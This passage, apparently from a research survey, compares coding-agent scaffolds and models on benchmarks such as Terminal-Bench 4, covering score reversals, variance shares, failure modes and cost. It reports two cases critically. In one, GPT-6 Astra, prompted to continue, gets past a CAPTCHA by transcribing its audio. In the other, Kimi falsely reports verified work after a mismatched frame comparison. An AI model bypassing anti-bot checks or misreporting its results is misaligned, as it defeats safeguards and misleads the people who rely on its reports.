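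The type of task can matter as much as its difficulty, even for a single strong model. Arjmandi (2026), in *Harness or Model?*, ran Claude Opus 4.8 on the same 80 private programming tasks in Anthropic's scaffold and in a neutral one called deepagents. The two scaffolds scored almost the same overall, at 48.8% and 50.0%. But Anthropic's scaffold was 9.0 points behind on the 61 tasks that involved changing existing software projects and 23.7 points ahead on the 19 contest problems. Arjmandi split the tasks this way only after seeing the results, and says the difference needs to be confirmed by a new experiment designed to test it.

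## Crossing frontier models with working scaffolds: when rankings reverse

Arjmandi ran only one model, so the experiment could not show whether a different model would have done better in the other scaffold. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five recent models in the same four scaffolds on three benchmarks and found that the best model can change with the scaffold. On Terminal-Bench 4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 beats OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in one scaffold and trails it by up to 30 points in the other three. All four scaffolds are complete enough for real work, so no score is low because the scaffold lacks something essential, such as the tools missing from half of Liu's scaffolds.

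### The 66 configurations

The other three models are GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, Kimi K3 from Moonshot AI and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Of the four scaffolds, pi is the smallest, with four tools for reading, writing and editing files and running shell commands. OpenHands, an open-source platform that works with models from many developers, has five tools, a limit of 500 steps and a "stuck detector" that ends a run when the model keeps repeating the same failing action. DeepSeek's own scaffold, DeepSeek Harness, has 26 tools. The fourth, openJiuwen, is a framework for building agents, which Li and colleagues used to build a coding agent with seven tools. They used this agent for every model and benchmark, and on two of the benchmarks they added a notice of the remaining time before each call to the model.

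TUA-Bench has 120 general tasks that an agent does through a terminal, and ALE-CLI has 99 tasks taken from professional work. Both give partial credit. Terminal-Bench 4 gives credit only for fully solved tasks, and it is very hard. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026), Kimi K2.7 Code, an older Kimi model, solved none of the benchmark's 66 tasks. Li and colleagues used the 63 that don't need a specialised graphics chip.

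The researchers ran five models in each of four scaffolds on three benchmarks, for 60 configurations. They added six native configurations by running Claude in Claude Code and GPT in Codex on each benchmark. They requested high reasoning effort in every configuration and otherwise left each scaffold's defaults almost unchanged. Each task counts once, so when an infrastructure fault spoiled an attempt, they reran the task and counted only the last attempt.

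### A reversal at the top of the table

These are the tasks that each configuration solved on Terminal-Bench 4, out of 63:

| Tasks solved | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | pi | openJiuwen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 25.75 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 34 |
| GLM-5.3 | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | 24.75 |
| Kimi K3 | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | 10.75 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 4.25 |
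| Average | 20.4 | 19.8 | 17.6 | 21.8 | 19.9 |

Claude leads GPT by 5 tasks in OpenHands but trails it by 11 in DeepSeek Harness, 19 in pi and 8 in openJiuwen. Claude does best in OpenHands and worst in pi, while GPT does the reverse. Claude would rank first on a leaderboard that used OpenHands for every model, but third, one task behind GLM, on one that used pi.

Switching from OpenHands to pi lowers Claude's score by 17 tasks and raises GPT's by seven, so the scaffold's effect changes sign and the models' ranking reverses. The two reversals make any division of credit between model and scaffold look strange. Suppose a company moves from Claude in OpenHands to GPT in pi, raising its score from 36 to 38 tasks. If it changes the model first, the model's credit is −5 tasks, or −250% of the gain. If it changes the scaffold first, the model's credit is +19 tasks, or 950%. The Shapley value gives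 the model +7 and the scaffold −5, although pi is the best scaffold in the table for GPT.

GPT's lead over Claude therefore depends on how the two are compared. It averages 8.25 tasks across the four scaffolds but is only two tasks when each model runs in its best scaffold.

### Variance shares from the same table

Li and colleagues do not report variance shares, so the shares in this part are calculated from their table.

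The total spread is the sum, over all 20 cells, of the squared distance from the overall average of 19.9 tasks, which comes to 2,652. It divides into three parts:

model = 4 × (5.85² + 14.1² + 4.85² + 9.15² + 15.65²) = 2,341

scaffold = 5 × (0.5² + 0.1² + 2.3² + 1.9²) = 46

interaction = 2,652 − 2,341 − 46 = 265

The numbers in brackets are how far the row averages, then the column averages, are from the overall average of 19.9. The multipliers count the cells in each row and column. The interaction is what remains after predicting each cell from its row and column averages. Claude averages 25.75 tasks and OpenHands averages 0.5 above the overall average, so we would predict that Claude solves 26.25 tasks in OpenHands. It solved 36, almost ten more.

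The model's share of the variance is 88%, the scaffold's 2% and the interaction's 10%. Someone who saw only these percentages might conclude that the scaffold hardly matters and that one can rank models in any of the four. But the shares change with the models in the table:

| Models included | Model | Scaffold | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| Claude, GPT and GLM | 48% | 11% | 41% |
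| Claude and GPT | 42% | 13% | 46% |

The last row adds up to 101% because of rounding. Most of the model's 88% share comes from the gap between GPT, which averages 34 tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which averages about four. Leaving out the three weaker models cuts the model's sum of squares from 2,341 to 136, but the interaction's only from 265 to 149. A buyer deciding between Claude and GPT already knows that both beat DeepSeek V4 Pro on these tasks, so the 88% is the wrong figure to use for that choice.

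The scaffold's 2% share is small because its gains with some models cancel its losses with others. Averaged across models, scaffold scores range only from 17.6 to 21.8 tasks, yet the choice of scaffold changes Claude's score by 17 tasks, or 27 percentage points.

The benchmark also matters. This is the same calculation for all five models on each of the three:

| Benchmark | Model | Scaffold | Interaction | Typical size of the interaction in one cell |
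|---|---|---|---|---|
| TUA-Bench | 33% | 30% | 37% | 2.8 points |
| ALE-CLI | 33% | 36% | 31% | 2.8 points |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 88% | 2% | 10% | 5.8 points |

The last column gives the typical distance between a cell's score and the score predicted from its row and column averages. Terminal-Bench 4 has the smallest interaction share but the largest interactions in points. Its share is small only because the models' scores differ so much on these hard tasks. Shares shrink further when the variance is calculated over single attempts and includes differences between tasks. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) attributes 32% of that variance to the task, 2.7% to the model and 0.3% to the scaffold.

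### One run per cell

Li and colleagues did not measure run-to-run variation, so the interaction shares above include it. Bjarnason and colleagues found a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs on 500 tasks. If Terminal-Bench tasks are about as unpredictable, a score on 63 of them has a standard deviation of roughly 1.5 × √(500/63) = 4.2 points, or about 2.7 tasks.

Noise of that size would produce about a third of the interaction sum of squares in the five-model table, and about a seventh in the table with only Claude and GPT. A more pessimistic assumption is that all 63 tasks are equally hard for a given configuration, which raises the standard deviation of a cell to about four tasks. Even then, chance would produce an interaction as large as the one between Claude and GPT only about one time in 50. By the same rough estimate, most of the interaction on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI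 is noise, though partial credit may make those scores steadier.

The gap between the two models almost certainly depends heavily on the scaffold, but it is less certain that the ranking reverses. The difference between two cells has a standard error of nearly four tasks, so GPT's 19-task lead in pi is far outside the noise, but Claude's five-task lead in OpenHands is not. Establishing that Claude is ahead in OpenHands would take several more runs of both models there.

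The other two benchmarks help to settle whether the pattern is real, since they use different tasks. This table shows the change in score, in points, when each model moves from OpenHands to pi:

| Change from OpenHands to pi | TUA-Bench | ALE-CLI | Terminal-Bench 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | −7.0 | −2.9 | −27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | +4.4 | +4.6 | +11.1 |
| GLM-5.3 | −9.3 | −3.9 | −9.5 |
| Kimi K3 | +8.2 | +8.9 | 0 |
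| DeepSeek V4 Pro | +1.1 | −3.5 | +3.2 |

Claude and GLM lose on all three benchmarks, and GPT gains on all three. Most of these changes are too small to trust individually, but noise has no tendency to move the same model in the same direction each time. DeepSeek V4 Pro's changes are small and vary in sign, so the choice between these two scaffolds seems to make little difference for it.

In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured run-to-run variation by repeatedly running seven unchanged models in three coding scaffolds. Swapping the scaffold changed about as many task outcomes as rerunning the same one, except in particular pairings of model and scaffold. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one model and led by 14 with another. In these exceptions, as in the reversal between Claude and GPT, the better scaffold depended on the model.

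Li and colleagues conclude that the support a model needs from its scaffold depends more on its habits than on its overall strength. GPT and Claude have the two highest average scores on Terminal-Bench, but with pi, the scaffold that provides the least support, GPT gets its best results and Claude gets its worst.

### Hung commands and missing feedback

To identify those habits, Li and colleagues compared runs of the same model on the same task in different scaffolds. In ten such pairs from Terminal-Bench, each with one run in OpenHands and one in pi, they classified all 192 failure signals, such as error messages and failed tests, and the agent's response to each. The model started the response without prompting in 180 cases. Most often it diagnosed the problem or wrote a targeted fix, which worked 116 times out of 133.

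The scaffolds therefore did little of the repairing, but they differed in whether they reported failures to the model. In pi, the shell has no default timeout, so a command that never finishes leaves the model waiting. Li and colleagues found 34 pi runs on TUA-Bench and Terminal-Bench that spent their remaining time this way. The other scaffolds stop such commands by default and report the failure to the model.

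One task shows the effect. Kimi had to move a text box to the left side of an image, and in both pi and openJiuwen it used GIMP, a free image editor that can run scripts. Both times its script lacked the command that makes GIMP quit, so GIMP finished the work and then waited for more instructions.

In pi, this was Kimi's first call to GIMP, after three setup commands. Neither Kimi nor the scaffold had set a time limit on the command, so the call never returned. The run ended at the benchmark's 40-minute deadline with no output file and scored zero.

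In openJiuwen, Kimi's first two GIMP attempts crashed. The error messages came back to Kimi, which moved the script into a file and simplified it. The third attempt hung, as the one in pi had, until openJiuwen's shell stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi worked out that the script had no command to make GIMP quit, and found that GIMP had already written the image. It then checked the image's size, background colour and text position pixel by pixel. When Kimi declared the task finished, the scaffold prompted it to check its work again, and the work passed one more check. The run took 11 minutes and earned full marks.

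Li and colleagues conclude that the scaffold signalled the hang and the model then recovered from it. They add that the successful run was partly lucky, because the hung command had already written its output. Kimi's failure in pi does not show that it cannot recover from a hung command, because it received no signal there that the command had hung.

The model and scaffold interacted within this single task, since Kimi needed both the scaffold's timeout and its own ability to diagnose the error. A model that sets its own time limits would not have needed the scaffold's timeout. GPT sets them on 56% to 67% of its shell commands in pi, which may be part of why it does so well there.

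The missing timeout probably doesn't explain all of Claude's fall from 36 tasks in OpenHands to 19 in pi. For it to do so, 17 of the 34 hung runs would have to be Claude's runs on Terminal-Bench tasks that it would otherwise have solved. Li and colleagues did not test the explanation by giving pi a default timeout and running the models again. They say their comparison does not isolate the effect of any single component, because the scaffolds differ in many ways at once.

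### Runs that ended early

OpenHands does supply a timeout, but its stuck detector hurts Kimi in particular. The detector ended 55 runs across the three benchmarks, 48 of them Kimi's. In those 48, Kimi called the editing tool without the text to insert, received an error and repeated the same call. Only one of the 55 runs scored above zero. Kimi made 282 attempts in OpenHands, so this failure ended about a sixth of them.

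On a Terminal-Bench task about repairing a payments pipeline, Kimi completed its design in OpenHands but then sent the same faulty edit four times, and the detector stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in pi and openJiuwen. Kimi avoided the error in openJiuwen, which has separate tools for writing a new file and editing an existing one.

It is hard to say whether the model or the scaffold is at fault for such a failure. The model repeated a faulty call that a better model would have corrected. But a detector that warned the model before ending the run, as Li and colleagues recommend, might have rescued some of these attempts. Dividing the credit requires deciding which of the two behaviours to treat as normal, and the scores provide no basis for that decision.

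Dropped connections raise the same question. On Terminal-Bench, 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in pi ended when the stream of text from the model's provider broke off. Li and colleagues score these runs as failures and attribute them to the scaffold's lack of resilience. If we blame the provider instead and exclude these runs, Kimi's score in pi rises from 11% to about 18%, still well below its 29% in openJiuwen. Starace had to make a similar decision about the attempts lost to an error in Anthropic's service.

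Scaffolds also differ in what they do when a model stops too soon. If a reply reaches the output length limit, pi ends the run, while openJiuwen keeps the partial reasoning and asks the model to continue. Of the 100 runs openJiuwen resumed this way, 48 scored above zero.

### A higher score from the wrong behaviour

openJiuwen's prompts to continue raised GPT's score on one TUA-Bench task in a way that the company running the agent might not want. GPT reached a CAPTCHA, a test that websites use to keep out automated visitors. In openJiuwen, pi and DeepSeek Harness, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. The run ended there in pi and DeepSeek Harness and scored zero. But openJiuwen sends a standard message telling the model to continue whenever it stops without marking the task as complete. After two such messages, GPT installed speech-recognition software, transcribed the audio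 version of the CAPTCHA, got past it and finished the task with full marks.

The message appeared in nine of GPT's 120 TUA-Bench tasks but changed the outcome relative to both other scaffolds only in this one, so its effect on the total is small. Still, the benchmark counts the extra task as a gain from the scaffold, although the other two runs handed the decision to a person, as many companies would want. Li and colleagues suggest that a scaffold should give the model a way to report that a step needs a human.

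### What a second look did not fix

Kimi failed 45 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks even in openJiuwen, the scaffold that suited it best. In 35 of these failures, it wrote a final report claiming that it had verified all the requirements. The scaffold prompted Kimi to check everything again in 54 of the 63 tasks, but this did not decide the outcome in any of the matched pairs that the researchers read. The reviewer in Huyut's simulated bank had the same weakness.

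A task to design a simulated games console shows how this happens. The console's video output had to match a reference image exactly, but the agent could not see the reference, so it had to build its own test. In openJiuwen, Kimi made real repairs that reduced the mismatch more than a hundredfold. It then removed the remaining mismatch by comparing frame 60 of its own test model with frame 40 of the console's output, and reported a perfect match. Asked to check again, it spent seven more turns using the same faulty comparison. The benchmark's grader found 123 of 61,440 pixels wrong and gave it a score of zero.

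In DeepSeek Harness, Kimi fixed the remaining defect and passed every test. But over the whole benchmark, Kimi did better with openJiuwen, by 18 tasks to 11. One run with each scaffold is too few to tell whether DeepSeek Harness helped on this task or Kimi happened to choose a better test.

### A pairing that holds across benchmarks

For four of the five models, the best available scaffold, native ones included, changes across benchmarks. GLM and DeepSeek V4 Pro both do best in openJiuwen on TUA-Bench, in OpenHands on ALE-CLI and in DeepSeek Harness on Terminal-Bench. Each task was run only once, so some of these changes are probably luck. For example, DeepSeek V4 Pro's best scaffold on Terminal-Bench beats the next best by one task.

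Kimi is the exception: openJiuwen is its best scaffold on all three benchmarks, by 5.6, 6.9 and 11.1 points. Li and colleagues compared openJiuwen task by task with Kimi's next-best scaffold on each benchmark. In total, openJiuwen scored higher on 55 tasks, lower on 27 and the same on 200. If the scaffolds were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about three times in a thousand. Removing the three tasks with the largest gains from each benchmark reduces openJiuwen's advantage but does not eliminate it.

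The advantage varies by type of work. On ALE-CLI, openJiuwen beats pi by 24.8 points across 19 life-science tasks and by 12.0 across 12 business and finance tasks, but trails by 2.3 across 18 computing and mathematics tasks. On this evidence, a team that used Kimi mainly for programming would have little reason to choose openJiuwen.

### Native scaffolds

A developer knows its own model well and can even train the model inside the scaffold it ships, so one might expect the native scaffold to be the best choice. Li and colleagues found that it was best for Claude on two benchmarks and never best for GPT. They count DeepSeek Harness among the general scaffolds, but DeepSeek's own model also ran in it, which adds a third native pairing. Here are the native scores beside the other scaffolds that ran the same model:

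| Score (%) | Benchmark | Native scaffold | Average of the others | Best of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude in Claude Code | TUA-Bench | 68.9 | 61.9 | 65.4 |
| | ALE-CLI | 54.3 | 49.5 | 53.1 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 49.2 | 40.9 | 57.1 |
| GPT in Codex | TUA-Bench | 63.7 | 64.3 | 66.4 |
| | ALE-CLI | 56.3 | 54.5 | 58.5 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 55.6 | 54.0 | 60.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro in DeepSeek Harness | TUA-Bench | 51.9 | 58.9 | 62.6 |
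| | ALE-CLI | 40.9 | 49.9 | 51.2 |
| | Terminal-Bench 4 | 9.5 | 5.8 | 7.9 |

The last column sets a hard standard because a best score is partly luck. Claude Code trails OpenHands on Terminal-Bench by 7.9 points, or five tasks, which is within the noise of two single runs. A company that chose Claude Code without testing would have beaten the average of the other four scaffolds on all three benchmarks. For GPT, the native scaffold is about average. For DeepSeek's model, DeepSeek Harness is the worst of the four scaffolds on TUA-Bench and ALE-CLI and the best on Terminal-Bench, where the model solves almost no tasks.

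Experiments on other tasks are also mixed. *SWE-Serve* (2026), which tests agents on the software that runs language models for many users, compared native scaffolds with mini-SWE-agent, a small scaffold that works with any model. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 each solved 75.5% of the 53 tasks in mini-SWE-agent, averaged over three runs. In their native scaffolds, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 73.6% and Opus 5 solved 69.8%. In *SWEeper-Bench* (2026), where agents look for unreported bugs by using a program and then fix them, GPT-5.6 Luna scored between 35.0% and 42.5% across five scaffolds and did best in Codex.

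### Does one scaffold ever win with every model?

*Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) tested seven scaffolds with GLM 5.1, Qwen 3.6-flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on repairs to real software projects, running each pair three times. Hermes Agent had the highest average score of any scaffold with all three models, while the relative performance of some other scaffolds varied more from model to model. So although Li and colleagues' results might suggest that every model needs its own search for a scaffold, a developer who wanted only the best one here could have tested any one of the three models and made the same choice.

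*When Agents Fail* (2026) found that the effect of a scaffold depended heavily on the model. Four models ran 45 SWE-bench tasks four times each in four scaffolds. On one of the experiment's measures, Kimi K2.7's result in each scaffold was 18 to 21 points away from what the averages for the model and the scaffold would predict. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B's results deviated in the opposite direction in all four. The DeepAgents scaffold also failed with a runtime error nearly twice as often with Kimi as with a MiniMax model on the same scheduled runs, and never with Qwen. The experiment is small, but it repeats each task, which Li and colleagues' does not.

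### Cost

The same change of scaffold can also make one model cheaper to run and another more expensive. On Terminal-Bench, moving from OpenHands to pi lowers GPT's cost per task from $5.40 to $4.66 but raises Claude's from $12.93 to $20.28. Claude also solves fewer tasks in pi, so its cost per solved task roughly triples, from about $23 to $67, while GPT's falls from about $11 to $8.

Spending more does not reliably raise the score. GPT costs $19.94 per task in DeepSeek Harness, more than four times its cost in pi, and solves five fewer tasks. DeepSeek Harness calls the model 11,879 times, compared with 2,560 for pi.

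For the same model, these costs change with the kind of work. On ALE-CLI, pi is cheaper than OpenHands for Claude as well, at $323 against $498 for the 99 tasks, and Claude scores only 2.9 points lower with pi. A company using Claude for similar professional tasks might reasonably accept the slightly lower score to save money, but on Terminal-Bench the same choice would cost more and lose nearly half the solved tasks.

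## Studies that find little scaffold effect on scores

Other experiments with working scaffolds find much smaller differences in score than those on Terminal-Bench 4. The best-controlled one is by Liu and Han, of Shandong University, who reran many of their configurations unchanged. Of their three scaffolds, Claude Code sends the model about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every request, OpenCode 7,000 and mini-SWE-agent 800. mini-SWE-agent gives the model only a command line and never shortens a conversation that grows too long.

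Liu and Han split tasks from SWE-bench Verified into 45 that annotators expected to take a person more than an hour and 447 easier ones. Seven models attempted the hard set, and four of them also attempted the easier set. The agents had no web access in the final runs. Liu and Han discarded early runs with web access because DeepSeek and Qwen models had downloaded the project's real fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

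These are the differences in the share of tasks solved on the larger set, in percentage points, with 90% intervals:

| Model | Claude Code minus mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code minus OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent minus OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
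| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

### Equivalence testing

A non-significant result is weak evidence that two scaffolds perform equally, because a small experiment will often miss a large difference. In their first runs on the hard set, Claude Code and OpenCode each solved 11 of the 45 tasks with Qwen3.6. The measured difference was zero, but its 95% interval ran from −11.8 to +11.8 points.

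Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two scaffolds perform about the same. The experimenter chooses a margin, the largest difference they would treat as negligible. They then test two hypotheses, that one scaffold is better than the other by at least the margin and that it is worse by at least the margin. If the data reject both at the 5% level, the experimenter concludes that the difference is smaller than the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies inside the margin, since a 90% interval leaves 5% on each side.

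Liu and Han tested for equivalence within a margin of five points. Claude Code, the most elaborate scaffold, and mini-SWE-agent, the most minimal, are equivalent within that margin with all four models. Averaged over the models, they differ by 0.2 points and are equivalent within two. Eight of the twelve differences in the table are within five points, and the other four all involve OpenCode with a Qwen model.

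Two scaffolds can be equivalent within a five-point margin and still differ in performance. With Opus 5.5, the interval for Claude Code's two-point lead over mini-SWE-agent lies inside that margin but excludes zero. Five points is also a generous margin for a model that solves about 94% of the tasks. Opus 5.5 failed 19 of 391 tasks in Claude Code and 27 in mini-SWE-agent. That difference might matter to someone who has to repair the failures, but it is only borderline evidence of a real lead (p = 0.057 before correcting for multiple comparisons).

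Liu and Han originally set the equivalence margin at ten points and tightened it to five after the first runs on the larger task set. Choosing a margin after seeing the data can make almost any two scaffolds look equivalent, but here the change made the test harder to pass. Five points is close to the smallest difference that a test on this task set can detect four times out of five.

### The scaffold that did worse, then better

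The first version of the study had five models, and only the two Qwen models attempted the larger set. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) reported that the only scaffold effect distinguishable from noise was a loss for OpenCode, which trailed by up to nine points. Liu and Han later added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Opus 5.5. On the hard set, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of 45 tasks with OpenCode in each of two runs, against 21 and 20 with mini-SWE-agent. OpenCode's lead was 14 points, with a 90% interval from 7 to 23. On the larger set, its lead with the same model was under two points.

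OpenCode's loss with Qwen3.8 seems to come from long replies. It limits replies to 32,000 tokens and does not prompt the model to continue after reaching the limit. This ended 34 attempts on the larger set, and 33 of them failed. Claude Code cut off replies in 52 attempts, but it prompted the model to continue and lost only one attempt this way.

Liu and Han tested this explanation in two ways. They raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on the 73 affected tasks, and successes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 attempts (p = 0.076). They also gave OpenCode the message that Claude Code uses to make a model continue, and reran 41 of the tasks. Success rose from 58.5% to 63.4% (p = 0.29). Both changes are in the expected direction, but neither is conclusive. The cut-offs also depend on chance. They ended 33 of the 41 original attempts, but OpenCode needed the new message in only 15% of the reruns.

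### Changing the scaffold against running it again

Liu and Han also counted how many tasks changed from solved to failed, or the reverse, between two runs. On the hard set, rerunning the same configuration changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, and changing the scaffold also changed 13%. Changing the model changed 26%.

If a scaffold were better suited to certain tasks, it should do better on those same tasks when the runs are repeated. Liu and Han looked at 12 cases in which only one of two scaffolds solved a task in each of two runs. The same scaffold succeeded both times in five cases, and the successful scaffold changed in seven, which is about what chance would produce.

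The equal rates of 13% are weaker evidence than they look, because they add gains and losses together, while a change in score is gains minus losses. On the larger set, the six scaffold changes in the first round of runs altered between 9% and 16% of outcomes, and the one rerun altered 13%. One of those six changes was between the two scaffolds whose scores differ by nine points with Qwen3.8. Changing the scaffold can therefore lower the score by nine points without altering noticeably more outcomes than a rerun does. The hard set also has only 45 tasks, so a true difference of 13 points would reach significance about half the time.

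### Shares of variance in single attempts

The smallest published figure for a scaffold's effect comes from *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a repaired version of SWE-bench Pro. The researchers ran three open models once in each of three scaffolds on all 642 tasks, for 5,778 attempts:

| Tasks solved (%) | mini-SWE-agent | pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5 | 96.0 | 97.7 |
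| Inkling | 89.9 | 84.1 | 91.6 |

They then divided the variance of the 5,778 outcomes, each either solved or failed. Differences between tasks explain 31.7% of the variance, differences between models 2.65%, the choice of scaffold 0.29%, and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. None of these explains the remaining 65%.

The same calculation on the nine percentages in the table gives 80% for the model, 9% for the scaffold and 11% for the interaction. Both sets of shares are correct. They differ because a single attempt scores either 0 or 100, while averaging over 642 tasks evens out differences in task difficulty and most of the luck.

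When the average success rate is p, single outcomes have a variance of p × (100 − p) in squared percentage points. Here p is 93.9, so that variance is about 570. The nine averages in the table have a variance of about 18, which is 3% of 570. The model, the scaffold and their interaction can together account for only that 3%. Their shares of it are nearly the same as before, since 2.65, 0.29 and 0.36 are 80%, 9% and 11% of their sum.

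A scaffold can be a useful improvement even when the choice of scaffold accounts for only a tiny share of the variance in single attempts. Suppose one scaffold solves 90% of tasks and another solves 96%. The better scaffold removes 60% of the failures, but the choice between them accounts for only 1.4% of the variance. The 0.29% measures how much knowing the scaffold helps to predict the result of one attempt at an unknown task. By that measure, the choice of model also matters little, at 2.65%.

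The unexplained 65% also combines the luck of particular runs with any tendency for some tasks to suit some configurations. Each configuration had only one attempt per task, so repeated attempts would be needed to tell how much of the 65% is a systematic effect of the scaffold on particular tasks.

For GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, scores differ by less than two points between scaffolds, but Inkling scores 5.8 points lower with pi than with mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 lower than with OpenCode. Inkling's gap between pi and OpenCode differs from GLM-5.3's by almost five standard errors, so the difference is very unlikely to be chance. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 score close to 100%, which limits how far a good scaffold could raise their scores. Moving from OpenCode to pi raises Kimi K3's failure rate from 2.3% to 4.0% and Inkling's from 8.4% to 15.9%. Inkling loses more than four times as many points as Kimi K3,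 but both models' failure rates nearly double.

### Fifty tasks and forty times the tokens

Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of programming tasks that agents do through a terminal. They calculated tokens per solved task by dividing the total tokens from all 50 attempts, including failures, by the number of successes.

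| Scaffold | Qwen 3.6 Plus: solved | Qwen 3.6 Plus: tokens per solved task | MiniMax M2.5: solved | MiniMax M2.5: tokens per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | 48% | 28,000 | 38% | 37,000 |
| OpenHands | 50% | 841,000 | 46% | 843,000 |
| OpenCode | 50% | 1,148,000 | 46% | 1,547,000 |

For either model, the scaffolds' scores differ by at most eight points, and most of the gaps are well within the noise. Goose and OpenCode, however, differ about fortyfold in tokens per solved task.

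The fortyfold figure may be too high. Vats and Golev mention differences in how scaffolds count tokens as one possible cause, but they consider the ratio robust because it uses each scaffold's reported total. Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen. In Liu and Han's experiment, even the first request from mini-SWE-agent contained about 1,400 tokens, and an agent normally resends the whole conversation at every turn. Goose's counter therefore probably leaves out much of the repeated text. The comparison between OpenHands and OpenCode doesn't have this problem, and its ratio is 1.4 with Qwen and 1.8 with MiniMax.

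The experiment is too small to exclude a large interaction. Goose trails OpenCode by two points with Qwen and eight with MiniMax, so the measured interaction is six points. Combining the published intervals gives a rough 95% interval of −7 to 19 points for the interaction.

Scaffolds with equal scores can also behave differently. OpenCode and OpenHands solved the same share of tasks with each model. But OpenHands succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts at writing a new program and OpenCode in 6, while OpenCode did better at fixing bugs and processing data. When OpenHands failed, it was often because it submitted a wrong answer or ran out of turns, whereas OpenCode more often ran out of time. Vats and Golev found these patterns with both models, although the counts are small.

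### METR's check of its own scaffolds

METR, a research organisation, estimates the time horizon of AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. METR usually runs models in two of its own general scaffolds. ReAct is a plain loop of actions and results. Triframe has the model propose several possible actions at each step, rate them and carry out the best one. Critics suspected that models would have much longer horizons in their developers' native scaffolds, because the developers have spent a lot of effort on them.

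METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code with the same model in ReAct, and GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in Triframe. METR estimated the uncertainty with a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random sample of the original tasks and recalculates the result. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, almost an even split. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%, so Triframe may have been better, but the difference was not significant.

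METR considered several ways it might have handicapped the native scaffolds. It raised the token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, and the result barely changed. Developers mainly build these scaffolds for people who check on the agent as it works, whereas METR's agents work alone. In Codex, GPT-5 often ended by offering to do more, although no user was present. METR also thinks better prompts, such as encouragement not to give up early, might have brought moderate gains.

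This is good evidence against a dramatic advantage for the two models' native scaffolds, but METR gives no interval that would rule out a moderate difference. The comparison also cannot measure an interaction between model and scaffold, because neither model ran in the other's native scaffold. There may be one, since in METR's preliminary measurements with its own two scaffolds, Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe.

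### Higher costs for similar scores

When scaffolds score about the same, cost becomes the main reason to choose one over another. Liu and Han calculated the cost of each attempt from its tokens and the developer's list prices. On the hard set, an attempt with GLM-5.3-Flash cost 1.81 yuan in Claude Code, 0.97 in mini-SWE-agent and 0.56 in OpenCode.

The cost depends on how much fixed text the scaffold sends with every request, how much of the conversation it keeps, and how many steps the model takes. With GLM-5.3-Flash, Claude Code took about 88 steps per task, so its 16,600 tokens of fixed text added up to about 1.5 million tokens. In mini-SWE-agent, 80 steps with 800 tokens of fixed text came to about 66,000. Models can reuse stored results for repeated text at a lower price, so the cost grows less than the token count. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the number of steps mattered more. The model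 took 141 steps in mini-SWE-agent and 104 in Claude Code, and mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens despite being the smallest scaffold.

The cheapest scaffold depends on the model. On the same 45 tasks, OpenCode was the cheapest of the three with GLM-5.3-Flash and the most expensive with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The size of the gap also varies, and on the larger set the most expensive scaffold for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash cost only 3% more per attempt than the cheapest.

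Some claims that a scaffold raises cost without raising scores rest on weak evidence about the scores. Over two runs, GLM-5.3-Flash solved 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a lead of 5.6 points with a 95% interval from −1.1 to 13.3. Each solved task cost 4.28 yuan in Claude Code and 1.36 in OpenCode. If the five extra successes reflect a real advantage, they cost about 25 yuan each, which some users would pay. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* gives stronger evidence. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-SWE-agent and 1.3 million in pi, and the interval for mini-SWE-agent's advantage in score has an upper limit of 3.2 points.

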